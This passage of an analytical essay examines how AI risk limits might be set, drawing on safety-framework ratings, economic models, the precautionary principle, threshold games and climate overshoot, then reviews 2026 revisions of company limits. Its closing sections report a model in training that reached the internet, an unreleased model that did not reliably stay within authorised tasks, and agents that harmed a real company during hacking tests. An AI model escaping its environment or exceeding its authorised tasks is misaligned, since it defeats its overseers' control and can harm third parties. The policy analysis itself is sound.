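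*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the commitments in twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic. For defining how much risk they would accept, Meta scored 22 per cent, OpenAI 16, xAI 13 and almost all the others less than 10. No company defined its risk tolerance by combining a severity with a probability, and none described a process for choosing that tolerance.

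The scores depend on a demanding standard that SaferAI, which produced the rating, had helped develop from practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries. SaferAI also contributed to the framework of one of the rated companies, G42. The rating covers only written commitments, so a careful company with a vague document scores badly. It also predates Anthropic's new policy of February 2026. But anyone can check the central finding by looking for a probability in the companies' documents.

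Campos and colleagues, also mostly from SaferAI, illustrate the format of a complete risk limit with the example of no more than a 10 per cent chance a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. As an actual limit this would be very loose, since a 10 per cent chance each year becomes a 65 per cent chance over ten years. A good reason to write down a number is that it makes this easy to notice. Campos and colleagues think regulators should ultimately choose the limit through a democratic process, as the FAA does for aircraft, but that companies should publish their own limits in the meantime.

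Some companies instead compare a new model with what is already available. Stelling and colleagues note that OpenAI's framework and the Anthropic policy they rated both allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor had already released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, on the grounds that one more such model adds little risk. But if each new model is allowed to add up to 1 percentage point to the yearly risk of a disaster, and each adds half a point, ten releases raise the risk by 5 points without any company exceeding its limit. Raman and colleagues call this a slippery slope, particularly for models with published weights, which nobody can withdraw. A limit on the total risk would avoid the problem, but someone would have to divide the total among competing companies.

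### Legal definitions of catastrophe

Lawmakers have been more precise about severity. The table compares the figures in California's SB 53, which apply to a single incident, with two company definitions that Stelling and colleagues report.

| Source | People harmed | Economic damage |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage |
| xAI's framework | More than 100 dead | More than $1 billion |
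| OpenAI's framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

OpenAI's figure for damage is at least a hundred times California's. A cyberattack that cost $20 billion would be a catastrophe under California's law but would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A company's report that a model poses no severe risk may therefore be true by the company's own definition but leave out events that the law covers.

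All these figures specify a severity but not a probability. Suppose one model has a 1 in 10 chance a year of causing an incident that kills 60 people, and another has a 1 in 10 million chance. The incident is equally catastrophic in both cases, so the severity figure can't distinguish a model that nobody should release from one that is safer than most industrial sites. SB 53 does require the risk to be "foreseeable and material", but it doesn't quantify those terms.

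A legislator who wanted to add a probability could take one from an existing limit. The HSE limit happens to start at 50 deaths and would give 1 in 5,000 a year. The Swiss limit for 1,000 deaths lies on a line with a slope of −2, so the limit for 50 deaths would be 1 in 2.5 million a year. The legislator would have to choose between these figures, which differ by a factor of 500, and decide whether the limit applies to each model, each company or the whole industry.

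## Arguments for and against setting a limit before the evidence is in

A legislator who has to choose between risk limits of 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 2.5 million might reasonably want to wait for more evidence about the risk. Waiting makes sense if it produces that evidence and if people can still act on it when it comes. Supporters and opponents of an early limit on AI disagree about whether each condition holds.

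### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out when uncertainty is a reason to hold back from something irreversible, such as felling an ancient forest. Their argument has three premises:

1. People can't undo the action, but if they hold back now they can still take it later.
2. They will learn more about its effects in the meantime.
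3. What they learn could change their decision.

Holding back from an irreversible action keeps open the choice of taking it later, and economists call the value of that choice option value. The action's expected benefits must therefore make up for the lost option value as well as the expected harm, even if the decision-maker is indifferent to risk.

Suppose a company could publish a model's weights, which would bring 10 units of benefit a year for two years. There is a 1 in 5 chance that criminals will find a way to misuse the model and do 80 units of harm in the second year. At the end of the first year, everyone learns whether the model is harmful, even if the company has not published it.

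| Choice | If the model is harmless (80%) | If it is harmful (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 20 | −60 | 4 |
| Wait a year, then publish if harmless | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| The same, but the delay itself does 6 units of permanent harm | 4 | −6 | 2 |
| Keep the weights, sell access now, and withdraw it after a year if harmful | 20 | 10 | 18 |

Publishing now has a positive average payoff, so it would pass a simple cost-benefit test, but the average payoff from waiting is twice as high. Waiting gives up 10 units in the first year but avoids a 1 in 5 chance of a net loss of 70 in the second, which is an average loss of 14. If the company can withdraw the model in time, as in the last row, it has no reason to wait.

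Delay can also do permanent harm. People may die of a disease that the model would have helped to cure, or a less careful competitor may gain a lasting lead. In the third row this harm is 6 units, which makes publishing now better than waiting. The same problem arises in climate policy. Charles Kolstad pointed out in 1996 that money spent on cutting emissions is hard to recover, so the prospect of learning more can also be a reason for smaller cuts now.

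Supporters of early limits can reply that a year's delay usually forfeits about a year's benefits, while published weights stay in circulation permanently. This argument is persuasive for a short pause by all the leading developers, but much less so for a long pause by one of them. Supporters also have to show that people would learn something during a pause. If nobody learned anything during the year in the example, publishing in the second year would still bring an expected loss of 6, so the company would never publish and would gain nothing by waiting.

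### A model in which time reveals the danger

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one, such as generative AI, that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous. A disaster does more damage the more capable the technology has become, and some sectors can't switch back. People learn only from the passing of time, so each year without a disaster makes them more confident that none is coming. A sector should switch when

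extra output this year > *μ* × *λ* × *s* × long-run loss

Here *μ* is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, *λ* is the yearly rate at which the disaster would arrive if it is, and *s* is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The long-run loss is the discounted value of the damage and lost output in a sector that can't switch back.

In their example, *μ* starts at 20 per cent, *λ* is 5 per cent and *s* is 50 per cent. The damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2 per cent a year, and the discount rate is 4 per cent. Their formula then gives these shares of sectors that should have switched:

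| Years without a disaster | *μ* | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

From about the third decade, the more promising technology should spread more slowly, because its potential damage also grows faster and delay loses little of the benefit. The technology's growth rate is close to the discount rate, so benefits that arrive later keep nearly all their present value.

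This paradox depends on the model's assumptions. If the discount rate is 5 per cent, the same formula still gives gradual adoption, but the faster technology is fully adopted sooner, after about 32 years compared with 36 for the slower one. Acemoglu and Lensman show that faster growth becomes a reason to adopt sooner if a disaster would do less damage in a sector than the sector produces. They add that faster adoption can be best if regulation prevents misuse.

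Even if the model is correct, it doesn't support a single limit for all uses of AI. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing each sector according to its potential harm. If that is impractical, regulators could keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a disaster has become sufficiently unlikely, and let the other sectors decide for themselves whether to use it.

### A model in which only use reveals the danger

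*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) argues that many harms come to light only when people use a technology, not through "lab learning", the learning that comes from time alone. In the paper's two-period model, if AI is harmful, the chance of finding out before the second period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it.

Let *b* be the benefit of full adoption in each period, *d* the damage if AI is harmful, and *w* the weight of the second period. When people can reverse adoption, they should adopt AI fully as long as the probability of harm is below

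(1 + *w*)*b* / (*d* + *wb*)

The formula in the January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but deriving it from the draft's payoffs gives a plus sign. With a benefit of 10, a damage of 30 and a weight of 0.9, the threshold is 49 per cent, compared with 33 per cent without learning. The table shows the best level of adoption in the first period, calculated from the same payoffs.

| Probability that AI is harmful | Nothing to learn | Use reveals harm, reversible | Use reveals harm, irreversible |
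|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 59% |
| 35% | 0 | 100% | 46% |
| 40% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 40 per cent, reversible adoption has an expected loss of 2 units in the first period. It is still worthwhile because people continue only if AI has proved harmless, and that is worth 5.4 units. If adoption is irreversible, an optimist should hold back somewhat, while a mild pessimist should try AI on part of the economy.

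These results hold only if people can survive the harm and it appears before the next decision. If it takes longer to appear, early adoption increases the damage without anyone learning from it in time. Gans mainly has in mind job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which he compares with the harms of earlier information technology.

The disagreement with Acemoglu and Lensman is partly about facts, which differ from harm to harm. OpenAI's agents revealed their hacking ability in tests before release, although they harmed a real company in the process. Psychological harm from chatbots is visible only among millions of users. Gans notes that a laboratory can find a system's direct effects but may miss how people change their behaviour in response. Before release, evaluators can therefore gather much of the evidence needed to set a limit on hacking ability, but not the evidence needed to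 set one on slow social harms.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones leaves learning out and asks how much risk of extinction the benefits of AI could justify. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone for each year of use. He made up the 1 per cent for illustration. Society should continue until

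value of a year of life = growth from AI / yearly risk

The value of life, measured as a multiple of a person's yearly consumption, is about 6 in the United States today and rises as people get richer. With 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent risk, people should stop when this multiple reaches 10.

When that happens depends on *η*, the measure from DICE of how quickly extra money loses value. If *η* is 1, consumption must rise 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a 33 per cent chance of extinction. If *η* is 2, people should stop after four and a half years, with a 4 per cent chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, they should never start, because the ratio is then 5 and a year of life is already worth 6.

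Jones also considers a risk that people run only once, when they first adopt AI. The table shows the highest such risk that would be worth taking.

| *η* | AI raises growth to 10% a year | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

When *η* is 2 or more, further wealth adds little to wellbeing, so it can't justify much risk. Longer lives can justify more, because they directly offset the chance of dying. The median estimate of 5 per cent in the 2023 survey of AI researchers would be slightly too high for someone with an *η* of 2 who expects only economic growth, but easily acceptable if that person also expects AI to double life expectancy.

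Jones treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of people, though he acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse. Giving more weight to the future doesn't always lower the acceptable risk in his model. In a scenario with unlimited wealth and an *η* of 2, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7 to 3 per cent if there is no medical progress, but raises it from 30 to 91 per cent if there is. Most people would take the 91 per cent figure as a sign that something is wrong with the premises.

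The model compares using AI with never using it, so it also leaves out option value. Jones accepts that it may be best to wait while safety research lowers the risk. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension* adds the option to pause to his model. A correction to its code in August 2025 showed that pausing was the best choice in some cases.

### The precautionary principle

People who distrust such models often appeal to the precautionary principle. Its weak form appears in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which states that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Few people object to this, but it only rules out one excuse for inaction, so a government could cite it to support either a reporting duty or a complete halt.

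The strong form puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead, as scientists and activists did in a statement at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998. Applied to AI, the argument is:

1. AI development might do serious harm.
2. Nobody may expose others to a risk of serious harm without first showing that the activity is safe.
3. Developers have not shown this.

Therefore they must stop until they have.

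In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that the precautionary principle forbids every option, including the precaution itself. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal, and a regulator who delays a drug for further testing may let patients die. A halt to AI development could likewise leave people without better medicines or defences against hackers, and nobody can show that a halt is safe. Sunstein thought the principle seems usable only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

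In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner answers Sunstein's objection that the precautionary principle forbids every option. He restricts the principle to cases in which people have no reliable probabilities, one option has a realistic and unacceptable worst outcome, and they care little about gains beyond what the safer option would provide. The restricted principle doesn't forbid everything, because most options carry no realistic risk of catastrophe. Sunstein himself has defended special precautions against catastrophic and irreversible harm.

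Whether AI meets Gardiner's conditions depends on what people expect to gain from it, which is also what separates the columns of Jones's table. People who expect only more wealth might care little about the gains, while people who expect to live twice as long would care a great deal. The restricted principle also doesn't determine what to do when either choice could realistically lead to catastrophe, for example if advanced AI could help someone start a pandemic and also help doctors stop one.

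### Choosing without reliable probabilities

Gardiner's principle is a restricted form of maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the publishing example, maximin ranks waiting above publishing because the worst outcome of waiting is 0 and that of publishing is −60. The ranking would be the same if the chance of harm were 1 in 5 million instead of 1 in 5. The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that anyone who followed the rule consistently could never cross a street.

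*In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* (Homeland Security News Wire, 2026) makes a similar objection about AI. Once extinction is a possible outcome, almost any sacrifice to avoid it looks tolerable. The article describes how, in 1942, physicists on the atomic bomb project asked whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere and calculated that the reaction could not sustain itself. Defenders of maximin can answer that their rule is for cases where nobody can do such a calculation, and nobody has yet done one for advanced AI.

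In robust decision-making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation, analysts test each policy against many plausible futures instead of relying on the single worst case. They identify the conditions in which the policy fails, then revise it to do acceptably in as many futures as possible. In the example, publishing is better than waiting if the chance of harm is below 1 in 7, or about 14 per cent. People whose estimates range from 1 to 10 per cent can therefore agree to publish without agreeing on the exact chance of harm.

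If the analysts' estimates range from 1 to 25 per cent, they need a different option. Selling access is better than publishing or waiting at every probability, provided the company can withdraw the model in time. This result depends on which futures the analysts include. For example, if someone might steal the weights during the year, selling access is no longer fully reversible.

### Stated probabilities of doom

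The term p(doom) often means the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called 10 per cent "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a December 2024 survey in which the middle half of the answers ran from 1 to 25 per cent.

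Hegemon's *We're all going to die?* (2026) argues that probabilities given for AI existential risk reflect personal confidence rather than calculated odds. Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026) warns policymakers that these numbers, unlike most forecasts they see, don't come from a validated method.

In November 2026, two writers in the Breakthrough Journal, which is generally optimistic about technology, criticised the figures on different grounds. They want analysts to trace the steps to a disaster and examine the assumptions behind any precise number. They also consider extinction the wrong standard. They cite a 2025 RAND study that ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads, even though such a war could kill hundreds of millions of people or more. In their view, the focus on extinction has distracted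 people from more plausible dangers, such as criminals and governments misusing AI. They add that the best-known incidents all involved models in training or tests, often with standard safeguards switched off.

This is a good reason not to derive a limit from p(doom). It is a weaker objection to limits in general, because a limit on hacking ability can be based on the break-ins of 2026 and on tracing how that ability leads to harm. The fact that the incidents happened during development doesn't strengthen the objection much, because the proposed limits would restrict development.

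Another response is to make forecasts that people can check. Harford describes a project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, in which AI systems estimate the chance of AI disasters of many sizes, starting with the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. They put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people below 0.5 per cent by 2030 and below 5 per cent by 2050. Their record on smaller disasters may show how far to trust their forecasts of larger ones. But if harm jumps suddenly, accurate forecasts of small disasters are weak evidence that forecasts of the largest are accurate too.

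### Pricing disasters that have not happened

In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) suggest starting with the cost of a disaster. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government agreed to share the largest terrorism losses with insurers. Each year the Treasury now describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers to estimate what it would cost them and the government. Most insurers have had to take part since 2017. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider with malware. Estimated losses from an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, exceeded $240 billion.

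Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar exercise for AI. Insurers have little data on AI disasters, but they know what it costs when a port closes or a cloud service fails, whatever the cause. The terrorism programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year. Repeating the exercise would also make officials think about countermeasures, which could be useful even if the loss estimates were poor.

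The main gap in insurers' estimates is that they cover the loss if the scenario happens, not the chance that it will. A loss estimate still makes the question of probability easier. Suppose a limit costs $1 billion a year and is meant to prevent a disaster that would cost $240 billion. On these figures alone, the limit is worth having if it lowers the yearly chance of that disaster by more than 1 in 240. People who can't agree on the probability may still agree on whether the reduction is larger than that.

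AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, which could help fill the gap in evidence. Investors in these bonds lose money if a specified disaster occurs, so the interest they demand indicates how likely they think it is. This can't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to settle the bonds.

Carpenter and colleagues concede that AI disasters could be global and set off further disasters, which would make them much harder to estimate than a terrorist attack. Insurers are also cautious about AI. EconoFact cites a 2025 report that OpenAI couldn't buy as much cover as its possible legal costs might require. That caution matters less for this proposal, which asks insurers for estimates without requiring them to sell cover, than for anyone who hopes insurers will enforce safety. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens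 to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a way to check how safe their customers were.

### Who may set the number

Developers know the most about their models and can change a limit quickly, but they don't bear all the harm. In one of Acemoglu and Lensman's examples, companies count only the square root of the social damage, so damage of 4 counts as 2. After 30 years, by their formula, companies use the slower-growing technology in 92 per cent of sectors, when the best share is 29 per cent. A developer that sets its own limit has the same incentive to set it too high.

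Regulators answer to the public, at least indirectly, and can bind every company in their country. Normal Tech argues that they must also be able to justify what they impose. It says a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that an unexplained probability of extinction is such a belief. This is a strong objection to a limit based on p(doom). But developers who expose other people to a serious risk also owe them a justification, and the claim that the risk is probably small is as controversial as the claim that it is probably large. Regulators can better justify a limit with test results, documented incidents and a stated level of tolerable harm.

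The people exposed to the risk have the best claim to decide how much of it is tolerable, but for the worst AI harms they include everyone alive and people not yet born. They would not all choose the same limit. If *η* is 2 and AI carries a 2 per cent yearly risk of extinction, Jones's model implies that the average American should refuse the risk, while someone with half as much to spend should accept it for about five years because they have more to gain from growth. Everyone faces the same extinction risk, so any limit will be higher or lower than some people would choose.

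These claims support dividing up the work. Elected representatives, with evidence of what exposed people will accept, would choose the tolerable risk. Independent experts would estimate which capabilities exceed it, and developers would have to supply the data and could challenge the estimates. People in other countries would have no vote, which is a reason to agree on the tolerable risk internationally. Congress has not chosen a tolerable risk, and Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* reported in October 2026 that its competing bills were unlikely to advance soon. This leaves American developers to choose most of their own limits.

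## What happens when a limit is disputed, revised or passed

A limit that developers choose for themselves lasts only as long as they are willing to keep it. Countries that share a limit are in a similar position, because each would gain by leaving the effort to the others. Economists have found, using games with real money, that whether groups cooperate anyway depends heavily on how precisely the players know the critical level.

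### Paying to avoid a shared loss

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had 400 students at the University of Magdeburg play a game in groups of ten. Each player had €11 and could buy up to 20 chips for the group, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member, whoever had bought it. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Each player also received €20 that couldn't be spent on chips, so that nobody would end up owing money.

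Players first proposed a total for the group and pledged a number of chips themselves, but neither was binding. After everyone had seen these, each player decided privately how many chips to buy. Each group played once for real, after five practice rounds with other partners. Nobody told the students that the game was about climate change.

If all ten players buy 15 chips, each ends up with €12.50, leaving aside the extra €20. A player who buys none while the other nine buy 15 ends up with €2.75, because the group falls short and everyone loses €15. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if the others cooperate. But if nobody else buys any, a single player can't prevent the loss, so a group can also get stuck with nobody buying chips.

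In other versions, players knew only that the loss was between €10 and €20, that the critical level was between 100 and 200 chips, or both. A computerised spinning wheel determined the unknown values afterwards, with every value equally likely. Ten groups played each version.

| Critical level | Loss per player | Average total proposed | Average total pledged | Average total bought | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
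| 150 | €15 | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 groups avoided the loss |
| 150 | €10–20 | 149 | 144 | 156 | All 10 avoided it |
| 100–200 | €15 | 166 | 158 | 77 | 9 had no chance of avoiding it and 1 had a 7% chance |
| 100–200 | €10–20 | 167 | 155 | 80 | 7 had no chance and 3 had chances of 9%, 14% and 20% |

All four groups that had some chance of succeeding failed when the wheel was spun. When players knew the critical level, 98 per cent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, and each of the two failures happened because one person bought far fewer. When players didn't know the critical level, most bought fewer chips than they had pledged.

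### How much uncertainty cooperation can survive

Suppose the critical level is somewhere between 100 and 200 chips and all ten players plan to buy their full 20. A player who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 and gives up €0.05. The total drops to 199, which adds a 1 in 100 chance of losing €15, an expected loss of €0.15. The player gains €0.80 on average, although the missing chip would have been worth €2 to the ten players together. The other nine have the same incentive to hold one back.

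Holding back pays whenever the range of possible critical levels is wider than

loss / (cost of a chip − benefit to its buyer) = 15 / (1 − 0.05) = 15.8 chips

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, using ranges on both sides of the dividing line and a fixed loss of €15.

| Critical level | Width of range | Result in ten groups | Players who bought at least what they had pledged |
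|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 avoided the loss | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | 4 were certain to avoid it and 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | None avoided it | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | None avoided it, though 1 had a 7% chance | 18% |

The results in the first and last rows match those of 2012 exactly, so they probably come from the same groups. The three rows between them are new, and they show that cooperation collapsed between a range of 10 chips and one of 20, as the formula predicts. Better science would therefore help only if it narrowed the range enough. Halving it from 100 chips to 50 would still leave players better off holding back contributions.

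The dividing line also depends on the size of the loss. If the loss were €100 instead of €15, the line would be at 105 chips, and players would have a reason to cooperate even with a range of 100 to 200. The experiments therefore show that uncertainty about a critical level prevents cooperation when the loss is small enough compared with the cost of restraint, not that it always does.

These games are good evidence about incentives, because the theory predicted where behaviour would change before the students played. They are much weaker evidence about governments and companies. The players were equal, anonymous strangers who met once and could not punish each other, while governments negotiate for decades, differ greatly in wealth and answer to voters. Every player also knew that the danger was real and would cost at least €10, whereas some governments and AI developers doubt that there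 is a serious danger.

Barrett and Dannenberg see the same pattern in climate diplomacy, where countries pledge less than their shared goal requires. If the critical level for carbon dioxide lies between 350 and 550 ppm, their model suggests that countries could agree that 350 is best and still end up above 550. The pattern could also have other explanations, such as cuts being more expensive than governments expected. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* cites evidence that players still cooperate more when they face an uncertain critical level than when they face only gradual harm.

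### Passing a tipping point without tipping

In the games, a group that fell short always paid the full loss. Some physical systems are more forgiving. Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*, argue that warming can pass a tipping point and come back without the system changing state, if the excess is small and brief compared with the time the system takes to respond. The condition is

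*R* / *D* < 16 × (*τ* / *t*<sub>over</sub>)²

*R* is the most by which warming exceeds the tipping point, and *t*<sub>over</sub> is how long it stays above it. *D* is how far below the tipping point warming finally settles. *τ* is the response time, or how long the system takes to recover from a small disturbance at that final level.

The number 16 comes from Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*. They assume that the excess rises and falls along a parabola. Near the tipping point, the state *x* of the system then changes at the speed

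d*x*/d*t* = *a* × (*R* − 4*Rt*² / *t*<sub>over</sub>² + *κx*²)

where *t* is the time from the peak, *a* measures how strongly the system reacts, and *κx*² is the feedback that can make a collapse run away. After a small excess, *x* returns to its old state. In the borderline case it moves at a constant speed *c*, so *x* = *ct*. Substituting this gives *c* = *aR* and *κc*² = 4*R* / *t*<sub>over</sub>², and therefore *R* × *t*<sub>over</sub>² = 4 / (*κa*²). Since the response time *τ* is 1 / (2*a*√(*κD*)), the right-hand side equals 16*τ*²*D*.

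The table applies the formula to two invented systems. Both have a tipping point at 2 °C, and warming finally settles at 1.5 °C.

| Highest warming | Longest safe time above 2 °C, response time 5 years | Longest safe time above 2 °C, response time 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 °C | 45 years | 890 years |
| 2.5 °C | 20 years | 400 years |
| 3.5 °C | 12 years | 230 years |

If the excess is four times as large, the system can withstand it for only half as long.

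Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues tested the idea on simple models of an ice cap, which responds slowly, and the Amazon rainforest, which responds fast. In one scenario, warming peaks at 3.5 °C and settles at 1.5 °C after 350 years. The ice cap disappears, but the forest survives because warming never reaches the forest's tipping point. In another, warming peaks at 5 °C but settles at 1.5 °C after only 120 years, and the ice cap survives while the forest dies. A single limit on peak warming can't protect both, because fast systems determine how high warming may peak and slow ones determine the level it must return to.

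In the model of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the tipping point was set at 4 °C of warming. The circulation collapsed when warming exceeded that point by 1 °C and took about 3,500 years to settle. It survived when warming exceeded the point by 2 °C, because warming then settled within 1,150 years.

These results depend heavily on where the tipping points are. The model assumes a tipping point of 2 °C for the ice cap. Armstrong McKay and colleagues' best estimate for the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets is 1.5 °C. If that is right and warming settles at 1.5 °C, *D* is zero and the formula allows no overshoot. The 2025 estimate for tropical reefs is 1.2 °C, so a return to 1.5 °C would not bring them back below their tipping point.

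The 2017 paper adds that random disturbances can tip a system even before it reaches the tipping point, so a "safe" overshoot is one with a low probability of tipping. Neither calculation accounts for one collapsing system pushing another over its tipping point. Cooling the planet by several degrees within a century may also be impossible with available technology. Mongabay's *Reversing warming quickly could prevent worst climate change effects* (2021) quotes a researcher outside the team who feared people would misread the findings as permission to wait a century before acting.

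### The 1.5 °C limit in late 2026

In September 2026, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) conceded that passing 1.5 °C of warming is "unavoidable", according to The Irish Times' *Battle to halt global heating at 1.5 degrees is lost* (2026). WRI's *Statement* (2026) puts the likely crossing within the next few years. UNEP's annual Emissions Gap Report repeated the finding in October. The finding refers to warming averaged over several decades, so UNEP did not wait for the 20-year record, which could confirm the crossing only around 2040.

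Warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8 °C around mid-century on the best path that UNEP still considers possible. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports a 66 per cent chance of keeping the peak within that range and about a 50 per cent chance of returning to 1.5 °C or below by 2100. Greenhouse gas emissions would have to fall from their 2025 level by 18 per cent by 2030 and 45 per cent by 2035. If countries fully carried out their latest pledges, emissions would fall by 5 to 8 per cent by 2030 and 11 to 15 per cent by 2035.

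People would also have to remove about 320 billion tonnes of CO₂ from the air and store it permanently, and UNEP is unsure whether this is achievable. At 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes, removing that much would lower the temperature by about 0.14 °C. The rest of the fall from 1.7 or 1.8 °C would presumably have to come from cutting emissions of methane and other short-lived pollutants. Every five years of CO₂ emissions at the current rate adds about 0.1 °C to the peak.

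If current policies continue, warming reaches 2.8 °C by 2100. If countries fully delivered their pledges and then continued with similar efforts, it would be limited to 2.6 °C, or to about 2.1 °C if they also met every additional net-zero target. The gap between pledges and policies appears to have narrowed since the previous year, but Mail & Guardian attributes this largely to a change in accounting. After the United States left the Paris Agreement, UNEP replaced the American pledge in its calculations with a projection from current American policies.

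People disagree about whether 1.5 °C still has a purpose. The headline of Common Dreams' *'We Must Pull Out All the Stops'* (2026) declares the target dead. According to Argus Media, UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, says it remains the goal but "must now be approached from above". Climate Analytics' *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026) accepts that overshoot is inevitable but criticises UNEP's September report for barely mentioning a fossil fuel phase-out.

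Because warming will pass 1.5 °C, that figure is no longer a limit but a level to return to. This is a weaker commitment because hardly anyone now in government will still be in office in 2100 to answer for it. Negotiators can still use 1.5 °C to calculate how much CO₂ to remove. But a planned overshoot also needs a limit on peak warming, and the only one governments have agreed on is "well below" 2 °C, which warming would exceed even if countries kept every promise they have made.

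### How AI companies' limits changed in 2026

AI companies have revised their limits much faster, sometimes before reaching them. In its first safety policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to define each level of safeguards before its models reached the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 at the third level without having fully defined the fourth. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the promise, and that its current policy did set capability thresholds for the fourth level. The company had not published the warning tests it had also promised. It did not include the promise's removal in the main list of policy changes on its website, but did show it in a marked-up document linked from the same page.

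In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a more important promise, to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This change removed the limit itself, so it did not stop or slow anything. A respectable argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may only give the lead to a less careful one. In June, Anthropic argued that a pause would hold only if the leading companies all took part, according to Scientific American. But if every company reserves the right to continue when its rivals are close behind, and they usually are, none will ever have to pause.

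On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework after the Hugging Face breach and that it had paused some reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks, as Axios reported. It kept its largest planned RL run on hold until 28 August.

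A framework that had not prevented the breach clearly needed revising. But a company that rewrites its rules while a model is approaching the highest threshold in them will find it hard to show that it isn't changing the rules to suit the model. Requiring an outside body to approve changes could remove most of that suspicion.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, and two days later it began releasing the model. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers has access to its full cybersecurity abilities. The 2025 framework allowed this because it requires safeguards for a Critical model but does not forbid its release. The threshold, which Astra passed 27 days after the first warning, slowed some of the work for a few weeks and changed the terms of release, but it did not stop development.

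OpenAI went further after a model in training reached the internet on 20 September. It stopped that training run and paused all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press reports that it promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. No threshold in the framework had set the conditions for ending the pause. OpenAI now says the pause came "at a real competitive cost", and complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

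OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters cited on 28 September. Shelving the release did not necessarily stop the company from using or improving the model internally.

### Anthropic's delay of six weeks

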